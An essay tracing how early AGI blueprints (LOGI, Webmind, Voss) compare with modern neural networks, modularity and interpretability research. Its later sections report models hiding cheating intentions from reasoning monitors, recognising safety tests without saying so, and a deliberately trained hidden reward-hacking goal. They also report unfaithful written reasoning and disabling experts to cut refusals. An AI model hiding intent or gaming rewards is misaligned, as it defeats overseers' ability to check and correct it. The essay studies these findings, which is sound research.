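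Charpentier agreed that the networks of the day only detected patterns, but he wrote that with "many more layers" and some other additions, "you can code just about anything". Yudkowsky insisted that memory, abstract thought and reasoning about oneself would not emerge spontaneously and that programmers would have to write them. His spreadsheet comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that neurons by themselves explain thought, but it is not a reason to expect a large network to fail. Charpentier's prediction could be right even if artificial networks were nothing like brains.

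### Learning in LOGI and Webmind

LOGI leaves more to learning than the 1998 draft did. Programmers write the senses, but the AI learns its concepts and beliefs. Yudkowsky expected much of the work to be steering the AI towards the right experiences, and he thought the most important skill for an AI developer was "knowing what not to program".

Yudkowsky's simplest method of learning is statistical. In a game where red objects open a lock, the AI treats the colour of each object as a point in a three-dimensional colour space. The objects that open the lock cluster more tightly than the full set of objects. The AI stores the cluster's centre and spread as the concept "red". It can then judge how red a new object is by its distance from the centre, or load the central colour into a mental image. The method uses one feature at a time, so it would miss a rule that depended on colour and size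 together. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind would need many ways to form concepts.

Goertzel's Webmind spread activation through its network using a variant of neural network mathematics. It also recorded what tends to happen at about the same time, using links in the style of Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between things that are active together. Goertzel wanted the system to learn about time and cause from experience, without special code for either. Webmind handled syntax with a formal grammar instead, though the team planned to train some language procedures on prepared examples.

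In his survey of rivals, Goertzel contrasted statistical learning of language with work on semantics. He wrote that a small Israeli company, whose engineers worked under his former colleague Jason Hutchens, was concentrating on statistical learning "rather than on deep cognition, semantics, and so forth". Statistical learning later gave language models a good deal of semantics, but on a scale that neither Goertzel's company nor the Israeli one could have afforded.

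### Voss's exception

In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) put learning from the senses at the centre of his design. Programmers would write a small set of basic abilities, and the rest would be "learned, not coded". He judged intelligence by how well a system acquires knowledge, not by how much it has, so he thought most of the work on large hand-built databases was wasted.

In Voss's design, artificial senses called probes turn sights, sounds or computer data into lists of feature values. The system stores each list as a point in a space of many dimensions. It merges a new pattern with an old one if the two are close enough, and deletes patterns that prove unimportant. He based this on "lazy learning", which keeps examples and does most of its generalizing only when it compares a new case with them. The system also links patterns that occur close together in time or space,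 so that one can call up another.

The network changes its own shape, an idea Voss took from Growing Neural Gas, which the computer scientist Bernd Fritzke published in 1995. Fritzke's method works roughly like this:

1. Start with two nodes at random places in the space.
2. For each new data point, find the two nearest nodes and link them.
3. Move the nearest node towards the point, move its linked neighbours a little too, and add the node's error to a running total.
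4. Remove links that have gone too long without renewal.
5. At regular intervals, add a node where the total error is largest.

The network becomes dense where the data are dense, and nobody has to fix its size in advance. Voss preferred this design to neural networks with a fixed layout. He also thought researchers paid far too much attention to back-propagation, the standard training method, which reduces errors by adjusting each connection according to how much it contributed to them. In a footnote to his chapter in the book edited by Goertzel and Pennachin, he describes back-propagation as powerful but not well suited to learning a little at a time.

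One of his planned tests was a simulated security guard that would learn a building's normal state by watching it, learn minor disturbances from examples, and raise a red alert for anything else. His prototype ran on a single 2 GHz PC. In 2002 he wrote that it could process several complex patterns a second against well over a million stored features, but in the 2007 version of the chapter he put the number of features at hundreds of thousands.

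Voss was right that a general AI would learn most of what it knows and keep it in a network instead of a database. But he was wrong to want to reach the level of an animal first and to call work on language at that stage "a costly sideshow", since the most general systems so far came from training on language by back-propagation. His complaint about back-propagation still applies, because a language model learns nearly everything in long training runs and its connections normally stay fixed while people use it.

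### What neural networks could do by 2002

The designers had more evidence for neural networks than their blueprints suggest. In 1998 Yann LeCun and his colleagues described LeNet-5, a convolutional network, which applies the same small feature detectors all over an image and so has to learn each one only once. It had about 60,000 adjustable numbers and misread about one handwritten digit in a hundred. Banks were already using a related system to read millions of cheques a day. LeNet-5 learned its feature detectors through training, which showed that programmers did not have to write the layers of a visual sense by hand. Gerald Tesauro's neural network TD-Gammon had also learned to play backgammon almost as well as the best humans by playing against itself.

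In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published LSTM, a neural network that learns what to remember over long sequences. Schmidhuber has two chapters in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, but they are about mathematically optimal learning and self-improving programs.

Statistical models of language were standard in speech recognition, where they typically predicted each word from the two before it. In 2000 Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues used a neural network to predict words, and it learned a list of numbers to represent each one. Their largest experiment, published in 2003, used about 14 million words of news and took three weeks on 40 processors. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained several simple programs to choose between easily confused words such as "then" and "than". The programs were still improving when the training text reached a billion words. This was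 perhaps the best sign at the time that adding data could help more than improving the design.

Researchers also had good reasons to doubt neural networks. Networks with many layers were hard to train, and many researchers preferred other methods. Training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. The fastest computer of 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator, could do about 3.6 × 10^13 a second, so it would have needed about 280 years. At full speed, the Earth Simulator could have trained the network that won the 2012 image recognition contest in about four hours, but nobody had yet collected the 1.2 million labelled photographs used to train it.

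In 2002 it was reasonable to think that existing neural networks were nowhere near general intelligence. But LOGI says that neural networks can learn any problem whose difficulty is low enough "relative to available computing power". If that is right, they would be able to learn harder problems as computers got faster. Yudkowsky fully expected computers to get faster, but he did not draw that conclusion about networks.

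### Tools without a stock of complexity

One of Yudkowsky's reasons for giving neural networks a small place was that, like search trees and semantic networks, they work without any existing complexity, so a programmer can add one to a project without first building a memory or a sense. He thought this explained why researchers kept reusing such tools, and he took it as another sign of physics envy. He had written in 1999 that thinking about things in general takes "lots of special-purpose code, not simplicity and generality". LOGI allows that the simple tools might help support an AI in its early stages.

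The simplicity of neural networks turned out to be a great advantage because thousands of groups could work on the same tool. An improvement that one group made for images often helped another with speech or text. Since about 2018, developers have commonly trained one large network on general text and then adapted it to many jobs. The trained network provides the complexity that LOGI found missing. Yudkowsky had good reason to think that a mind needs this complexity, but he did not expect a generic tool to produce it.

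Text for such training was already plentiful. In 2008, when Hanson was defending Cyc on Overcoming Bias, a commenter asked whether anyone seriously imagined an AI that would ignore curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web, which is close to what later happened.

Later evidence also counts against Yudkowsky's claim that programmers would have to write abstract thought and reasoning about oneself. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that it had rewarded only for giving correct answers in the right format. During this training the model's solutions grew longer, it began to recheck its steps, and its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. The text it had learned from earlier must have contained many examples of people checking their work, which helps explain the habit, but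 nobody wrote a module for it. Long-term memory fits his prediction better, since developers usually add it as a separate store that the model can search.

### The red lemon

LOGI's most precise objection to neural networks is that there is no obvious way to teach one to impose a feature on a mental image. Yudkowsky agreed that a network could easily learn to recognize red from labelled examples, but his AI also had to make an imagined lemon red while keeping it a lemon. He gave that job to feature controllers.

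It is hard to decide what to reward. If the network has already learned to detect red, the natural way to score an altered picture is by how strongly the detector responds. But a flat, bright red patch shaped like a lemon would probably score higher than a convincing red lemon with highlights and shadows. Replacing the lemon with some other red object would also score well. Yudkowsky conceded that a network might conceivably learn to make the smallest change that works, but he was not sure that this was the right rule, and he strongly doubted that people form concepts this way.

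He was right about that score. The Google pictures filled up with dogs' faces when a detector's response was the only goal. By then, researchers had also shown that changes too small for people to see could make a network confidently misidentify a picture.

The solution was to score more than the redness. In 2017 Jun-Yan Zhu and his colleagues at Berkeley introduced CycleGAN, which learns from two piles of photographs with no matching pairs. They used it to turn horses into zebras and apples into oranges. For the lemon, one pile could hold yellow lemons and the other red fruit of a similar shape. One network, *G*, turns a lemon *x* red. A second, *F*, has to turn the result back into the original. A third acts as a critic and learns to tell real red fruit from altered pictures. In simplified form, training *G* and *F* tries to reduce

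how easily the critic detects the fake + λ × |*F*(*G*(*x*)) − *x*|

where λ sets how much the return trip counts. The critic penalizes the flat patch because real fruit does not look like that. The second term penalizes replacing the lemon with a different fruit, because *F* could not then recover the original. Even this has a loophole. Another group found that *G* could encode the original picture in noise too faint to see, which *F* then used to restore it.

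Later image editing models learned from matched pairs of pictures. For InstructPix2Pix, Tim Brooks, Aleksander Holynski and Alexei Efros used a language model to write editing instructions and an image generator to make about 450,000 pairs of before-and-after pictures. A network trained on these pairs could edit real photographs on request. Current image models can easily make a lemon red and keep its dimples, though they sometimes change things nobody mentioned.

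LOGI also asked for a single stored pattern that could both recognize red and impose it. Image generators come fairly close. In 2023 researchers used one to identify what pictures showed. They added noise to a picture, had the generator remove it under several descriptions, and chose the description that gave the most accurate result. But these generators learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images, whereas the AI in LOGI was supposed to learn "red" from a few rounds of a game. LOGI's objection was wrong about what networks could learn to do, but they have needed far more examples than LOGI allowed for.

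### Smooth fitness landscapes

LOGI also contains a strong argument for neural networks, though Yudkowsky presents it as a difficulty for programmers. It concerns a program's fitness landscape, which is a map of every possible version of the program, with similar versions close together and better ones on higher ground. If the landscape is smooth, a small change makes the program only a little better or worse, so a search can improve it step by step. On a jagged landscape, most small changes make the program much worse.

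A small change to ordinary code can greatly change what it does. For example, changing a single "<" to ">" may prevent a loop from ever starting. In a neural network, changing the strength of a connection from 0.50 to 0.51 makes an input of 10 contribute 5.1 instead of 5, which hardly changes the output.

Yudkowsky traced the difference partly to history. Every living thing comes from a very long line of successful mutations, so its design has to tolerate small changes. Human code comes from a programmer's thoughts instead. A slight change in those thoughts would probably produce another working program, but a random change to the finished code usually breaks it. He called such code "crystalline". He thought AI programmers would have to design error tolerance into the system, since the code would not provide it, and that in the long run an AI with a sense for code might solve the problem.

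Lenat had run into the same jagged landscape when changes to his page-long LISP rules stopped producing anything useful, so he split the rules into slots. Both men were trying to make ordinary code respond more usefully to changes. The alternative was to build most of the mind as a neural network, where the landscape was already fairly smooth, meaning that a small change usually had a small effect. Back-propagation depends on this smoothness because it uses the effect of a tiny change in each connection to decide which way to adjust millions or billions of them at once.

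Language models mostly support what LOGI says about networks. Engineers often round a model's parameters from 16 bits to 4 to save memory, and the quality drops only slightly. But in 2024 researchers found that removing one particular parameter from a model with about seven billion left it unable to write sensible text. A small change can therefore break a language model too, though far fewer small changes do so than in ordinary code.

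### What the designers said later

Yudkowsky later asked visitors to his website to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, which covers the 1998 draft but not LOGI. By 2008 he was judging AI designs by probability theory. Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, summarized one of Yudkowsky's points as saying that elegant probabilistic methods work much better than messy extensions of logic. This brought Yudkowsky closer to statistics but not to neural networks. In essays that year he still criticized people who expected a network to be intelligent because it resembled a brain.

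In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote about AlphaGo Zero, which had learned to play Go better than any human after three days of playing against itself, without studying human games. He treated this as evidence against Hanson, who had expected progress to depend on many separate pieces of knowledge. It was also evidence against his own position in 1999, when he wanted lots of special-purpose code. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that GPT-4 was more capable than he had expected this kind of network to become. He had changed his mind about what neural networks could do, but he still thought they were a dangerous way to build a mind.

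Goertzel has changed his position less. In Goertzel and Pennachin's book, the chapter on Novamente, the system he built after Webmind, has sections on probabilistic inference and pattern mining. Its successor, OpenCog, was designed to use deep learning for perception. In a 2023 paper he argued that language models would not reach human-level general intelligence by themselves but could be valuable parts of a larger system. He still treats neural networks as one part of a larger design, but he gives them a much bigger role than they had in Webmind.

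Voss went on to sell a version of his system for handling telephone calls. According to the Atlas Society's *Peter Voss*, a promotional biography, his current product has replaced thousands of call-centre agents. He evidently still favours his own approach, as the biography also lists a paper he co-wrote called "Concepts Is All You Need: A More Direct Path to AGI". The title plays on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

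### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power eventually win by a wide margin. Researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs instead, he wrote, which helps at first. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computing power grows, and his examples included chess, Go and vision.

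Another of Sutton's examples was the American government's speech-recognition contest of the 1970s, which he described as a victory of statistics over human knowledge. Hearsay II, the first system on Yudkowsky's 1998 list, lost to Harpy, a simpler program from the same university. Harpy searched a single large network of possible pronunciations, which its builders had compiled from hand-made knowledge about words and grammar. The contest therefore supports Sutton's point about search better than his point about learning.

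Sutton also wrote that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", so researchers should build in only the methods that can find this complexity. Yudkowsky had started from much the same belief but concluded that programmers would have to supply a great deal of the complexity.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that people were still part of the process. He pointed out that convolutional networks work well because their designers built in the assumption that an object is the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. His point also applies to later systems. Engineers designed the attention mechanism that lets a language model relate each word to the others, and they connect the model to search engines, tools for running code and memory stores.

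A 2020 experiment helps show when built-in structure matters. Researchers at Google tested the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and drops most of the assumptions built into convolution. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, but as well or better when trained on about 300 million. Built-in structure had made up for a shortage of data. In 2002 the designers had little data and slow computers, so it made sense for them to build in a lot of structure to get a first system working, but they were wrong to assume that later systems would need it just as much.

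## Expectations of modular and inspectable minds

Building in a lot of structure also promised the designers a mind that somebody could look inside. The promise combined four claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- The mind has separable parts.
- Its programmers can read what those parts do.
- The AI can read its own workings and revise them.
- Somebody can find its goals and check them.

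A human brain has areas with different functions, but neither a surgeon nor the person can read the person's beliefs in them. Eurisko was easier to inspect, because both Lenat and the program itself could read and rewrite its rules, but it had no statement of its aims for anyone to check.

### Parts for jobs, not for abilities

LOGI calls the human brain "highly modular" and proposes a similar system for AIs. Yudkowsky took this expectation mainly from Tooby and Cosmides, while Goertzel shared Minsky's picture of a mind made of cooperating agents.

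In LOGI, Yudkowsky wrote that one subsystem contributes to many talents and one talent draws on many subsystems, and that the same holds between talents and skills. Memory would help with chess, conversation and programming, and chess would need imagery and planning as well as memory. He thought programmers expected one part per ability because they were used to writing one piece of code per problem. The claim that an AI's parts are separable is therefore weaker than it sounds, because the owners of an AI that turned out to be good at something dangerous could not count on finding a single part to remove.

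LOGI also explains why the brain has separate areas. Nerve fibres take up space, so most connections have to be short. Signal delay alone would not stop distant neurons from working closely together. A signal in a fast fibre travels at about 150 metres per second, and a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a signal can cross the whole brain between one firing and the next.

A network on a chip has no comparable penalty for linking any unit in one layer to any unit in the next, so it lacks this reason to divide into areas. In 2013 Jeff Clune and his colleagues found in simulations that networks evolved with a penalty for each connection became modular, while networks without the penalty mostly did not.

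### Who was supposed to read the mind

Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would understand an AI's parts. This assumption is clearer in his 2001 milestones and his 1998 complaint that trained networks are hard to untangle than in LOGI. LOGI says little about people reading an AI's thoughts, and it uses "opacity" to mean content that the AI itself cannot modify. Eurisko's decomposable heuristics encouraged the assumption, as did Marr's theory of vision, in which each stage has a known function.

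But LOGI also calls for the AI to learn its concepts from experience. Programmers would write the machinery that forms concepts, and the concept "butterfly" would be whatever pattern that machinery extracted from a messy store of memories. Yudkowsky thought it would be unhealthy for human programming skill to play a permanent role in improving such patterns. People could then read the code for learning concepts without necessarily being able to understand the concepts the AI had learned. His example of "red" hides this difficulty because a centre and a spread in colour space are a few numbers that anyone can interpret. Nothing suggests that the patterns for "fragile" or "unfair" would be as easy to understand.

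The AI's work on itself would make this worse, because as the AI improved, less of it would match anything a programmer had written. LOGI uses the term "self-encapsulation" for the stage when some components exist partly because the AI redesigned them.

Goertzel accepted some of this from the start. In his 1990s books he argued that people can often predict what kinds of pattern a complex system will produce even when they cannot predict its exact states. Webmind's programmers could open any node and read its links, but the system's thoughts were supposed to be patterns of activity across many nodes. These patterns would emerge as the processes adapted to one another, so he could not expect to know their details in advance.

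A mind can be unpredictable and still be inspectable. Forecasters cannot predict a storm a month ahead, but they can map it when it arrives. They need instruments to do this, and Webmind's team would likewise have needed some way to find a thought spread over thousands of nodes.

### Aisa and the word "I"

LOGI is much more explicit about an AI inspecting its own mind. People can remember a birthday party, but they can't observe how their brains store the memory, form concepts or divide attention. Computers seemed better suited to self-observation, because they can copy their state exactly and keep an execution trace, a record of every step a program has taken. Yudkowsky listed better introspection among the advantages that artificial minds would "probably" have over human ones.

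He also warned that a real AI might lack the conveniences of ordinary programs, because he thought calling it a program would be like calling a person a cell. The warning holds for language models. A complete trace of a 32-billion-parameter model producing one word would contain roughly 64 billion arithmetic operations, and reading them would explain almost nothing.

To show what useful self-knowledge would involve, LOGI imagines an AI named Aisa and asks when it could legitimately use the word "I":

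1. Aisa senses when it is using a particular heuristic.
2. It learns to predict when it will use the heuristic and what will happen.
3. It acts on what it has learned, for instance by giving more computing power to a process that tends to produce useful thoughts.

Yudkowsky thought this was enough to make "Aisa is using heuristic X" meaningful, but perhaps not "I am using heuristic X". He recalled Lenat's remark that Cyc knew there was a thing called Cyc and that Cyc was a computer, but did not know that it *was* Cyc.

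He answered that planning makes the difference. If a plan needs three steps, the first is pointless unless the other two follow, and whether they follow depends on Aisa's later decisions. Aisa can decide its own actions but can only predict those of Aileen, a similar AI. Aisa resembles Minsky's B-brain in that it watches its own activity, though a B-brain doesn't need an idea of itself.

A weak AI would begin revising itself by working on small parts, using simple performance measures supplied by programmers. LOGI describes four stages of understanding. At first the AI can only speed up code without changing the method, as a compiler does. Next it understands what pieces of code are for, so it can see that two differently built lists do the same job. Then it can connect a method with a measure of its usefulness, such as how fast the method retrieves a concept. Finally it understands how a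 method contributes to intelligence as a whole. Eurisko was the precedent for a program improving its own rules, and the codic cortex was supposed to let an AI perceive its code. The early stages depend heavily on separable parts, since a weak AI can't test an improvement to a component it can't isolate.

### Goals in one place

*Creating Friendly AI* defines friendliness by how an AI behaves, not by any particular mechanism inside it. But the paper is about the internal design that would reliably produce that behaviour, which required goals distinct from beliefs.

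Yudkowsky illustrated the distinction with an imaginary planet where the Dexters, who want everyone to drive on the right, fight the Sinisters, who want everyone to drive on the left. Both groups ultimately want fewer accidents, so their quarrel is over the factual question of which side is safer. An AI controlling traffic should therefore aim to reduce accidents and choose whichever side the evidence favours. Someone checking this AI would need to know why it kept cars on the right, because evidence could change its choice if it believed the right was safer, but not if it valued driving on the right for its own sake.

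LOGI gives the matching rule, which comes from classical decision theory:

desirability of *e* = U(*e*) + Σ P(*f* | *e*) × U(*f*)

U is the value the AI places on an event for its own sake, and P(*f* | *e*) is the probability that *e* will lead to a later event *f*. Suppose a lower speed limit has no value in itself, but has a 90% chance of preventing an accident (worth 10) and a 20% chance of delaying an ambulance (worth −30). Its desirability is 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 3. If the AI learns that the chance of a delay is 40%, its desirability falls to −3 and the lower limit is no longer a goal of the AI.

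*Creating Friendly AI* calls such a goal system "cleanly causal". Human motives are not cleanly causal. The sex drive evolved because it led to reproduction, but it persists when people use contraception. Yudkowsky admitted that his rule might look like another oversimplified definition from old-fashioned AI, but said that for once he would defend one.

Even a goal stored in one place might be hard to check. Yudkowsky pointed out that people use a great deal of mental complexity to judge whether an act is friendly, and he hoped to build an AI that understood all of it. A goal that complex would not fit on a page. LOGI adds that an AI might treat its current statement of morality as an approximation to something it was still working out, so an inspector would find only a hypothesis.

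*Creating Friendly AI* also proposes a "flight recorder", named after the device used to reconstruct plane crashes. The paper's description of perfect software includes reliability that designers can explain to people who don't program. This was an ideal rather than a plan, since the same description includes a telepathic user interface.

### Whether trained networks have parts

Training can produce specialized parts that nobody designed. Badr AlKhamissi and his colleagues (2025) looked for them in 18 language models with a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They picked the units whose responses to sentences differed most from their responses to lists of made-up words. Switching off 1% or less of these units badly damaged the models' performance on language tests, while switching off the same number of random units had little effect. Some models also had units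 specialized for reasoning or for thinking about other people's beliefs, but this varied a lot between models.

Many current models also have built-in divisions. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. In 2024, the developers of Mixtral looked for the specialization by subject that the word "expert" suggests and did not find it. The router sent biology and philosophy papers to much the same experts and seemed to respond more to syntax, such as indentation in computer code. Later models with more and smaller experts showed more specialization by subject.

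SAFEx, a 2025 study, found that disabling only 12 of the 6,144 experts in a Qwen3 model reduced the model's refusal rate for harmful requests by 22%. The model still made most of its refusals, so refusal did not depend on those 12 experts alone. This is closer to LOGI's many-to-many arrangement than to a mind with one part for each ability.

### From neurons to features, and back

People can know that a part of a mind exists without knowing how it works. Many researchers came to think that neural networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. They called this superposition. LOGI had allowed for something similar in the brain, where each group of neurons might correspond to several stored memories and each memory to several groups.

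A feature dictionary is a second network that tries to undo the packing. If *x* is the list of numbers that describes a layer's activity at one moment, the dictionary rewrites it as

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activity, and each *f* measures how strongly that pattern is present. There may be millions of patterns, but training penalizes using many at once. Ideally, each pattern stands for a single thing, such as Texas.

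In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers used a related method, with 30 million features, to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to "Austin". Replacing those features with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the Texas features had helped cause the original answer.

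Researchers also found how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total at around 92, while another computed that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Combining these results gave 95. At least for this sum, the model did not carry digits from one column to the next.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours to analyze, and the features captured only part of the computation. Bushnaq (2024) had already pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a single layer's activity with the best available dictionary reconstruction usually made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

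In a more recent informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers may have given up on single neurons too early. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. About 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

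He thinks many neurons have functions that look unrelated but developed from a single one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

If Cammarata is right, training produces more readable parts than Yudkowsky feared in 1998. But Cammarata himself says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of this kind, so leaving 2% unexplained would still leave out tens of thousands. Even a complete list of what each neuron responds to would not explain how they work together.

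Another Goodfire study found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity in mixture-of-experts layers raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. testingthewaters (2026) praised the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but noted that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs. The post also says that researchers first took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour before it happened. Labels that fit a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may not help much with that, because surprises are most likely on untried inputs.

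### Anthropic changes its priorities

Two leading teams have meanwhile moved away from explaining whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced its shift on 1 December 2025. Smith and colleagues described it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for safety. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda used an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized safety tests as tests, which made its good behaviour in them hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal patterns associated with that recognition and watched how the model's behaviour changed. They could do this with a simple technique, without a full account of the model.

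Anthropic followed on 3 December 2026 with *Interpretability team priorities update*, in which Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The designers of 1998–2002 hoped to understand their own machines in very nearly the same way. The team now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had found a complete account difficult to achieve, but was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text.

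In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues described one such translator in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a description in words, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the words alone. Both receive a greater reward when the recovery is more accurate. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. They also helped reveal cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so.

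The weakness is that training rewards accurate recovery, not true or readable descriptions. CycleGAN, trained on a similar round trip, learned to encode a picture in noise too faint to see, and a description could in principle carry information in its wording that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

Simpler tools have problems too. Anthropic's J-lens reads words from a model's middle layers by estimating how activity there affects later output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that noisy data corrupted some of its readings and that an improved version had to filter out spurious words.

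Still, the field has moved quickly. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al.) listed monitoring for unsafe thinking as an open problem. By December 2026, Anthropic was running monitors based on tools of this kind in production, though Lindsey's team did not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

### What models can report about themselves

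The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is how people explain addition, but the trace showed that the model had used a different method. It had learned both to add and to describe addition, and nothing in its training had made its description match its method.

Anthropic published a more direct test by Lindsey in October 2025. He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and almost never reported a thought when none had been injected. It often noticed the concept before it had affected anything the model wrote, so in those cases the model could not have been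 guessing from its own words. Anthropic described this ability as "limited but functional".

These results correspond fairly well to Aisa's three steps. Models can sometimes sense an internal state. Felix Binder and his colleagues found in 2024 that models could learn to predict their own answers better than other models trained on the same answers could, though only on simple tasks. Lindsey also found that models have some control over their internal activity. When he told a model to think about a word while copying out an unrelated sentence, its internal activity represented the word more strongly than when he told it not to. Nobody designed a sense for these abilities, and they are far less dependable than the introspection hoped for in LOGI.

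Written reasoning is not a complete record either. In 2025 another Anthropic team added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. These models are old now, but the problem may be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

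A language model can read and edit the program that trains it, which is ordinary code. To change what it has learned, however, the model would normally run more training and measure the effect, as its human developers do.

### Looking for a goal

In March 2025 Anthropic tested whether people could find a goal deliberately hidden in a model. Samuel Marks and his colleagues trained the model to exploit errors in the automatic scoring system used in its training. It had learned, for example, that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the hidden objective using feature dictionaries, interviews and searches through the training data, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

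All the successful teams could search the training data that had created the problem. Training data would rarely point so clearly to a goal that arose by accident. In a later test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues withheld the training data, and AI agents using their translator could still sometimes work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

In both experiments, researchers had given the model its goal, so the results don't show that models generally have goals as distinct as the one in *Creating Friendly AI*. The effects of training suggest that they don't. In a goal system of that kind, correcting the top-level goal would correct everything that depended on it. Lindsey's team writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But training GPT-4o to write insecure code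 without disclosing it made the model hostile on unrelated subjects. Nobody can yet reliably predict how far a change will spread by looking inside a model.

### Requirement or forecast?

Yudkowsky could answer that he was stating how people ought to build AI, not predicting how they would. This is the right reading of the claim about goals. The abstract of *Creating Friendly AI* describes features "required" for a benevolent AI, and his institute published guidelines recommending such features to developers. In 2009 he was still arguing that a machine with reliable goals would have to modify itself precisely.

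The answer works less well for separable parts. LOGI expects AIs to be about as complex as the human mind but "inevitably less messy". This forecast assumed that people would design most of the parts, but they designed the training instead.

A requirement also has to be possible to meet, and no method existed for meeting this one. Cyc was readable but not very capable, and nobody has built a capable mind around a clean goal system. Developers who accepted the requirement would have had to wait for a method. Those who went ahead without one now have to inspect their models after training, which interpretability researchers are trying to make possible.

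*Creating Friendly AI* held that no such safeguard should depend on the AI having limited intelligence. Present monitors may not meet that requirement. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that when it penalized a model for revealing in its written reasoning that it meant to cheat, the model learned to hide its intentions and often went on cheating. Monitors that read internal activity could fail in the same way if developers trained models to pass them. But a hand-built design would not automatically have been safer, as Lenat found when Eurisko's rule H59 began crediting itself.
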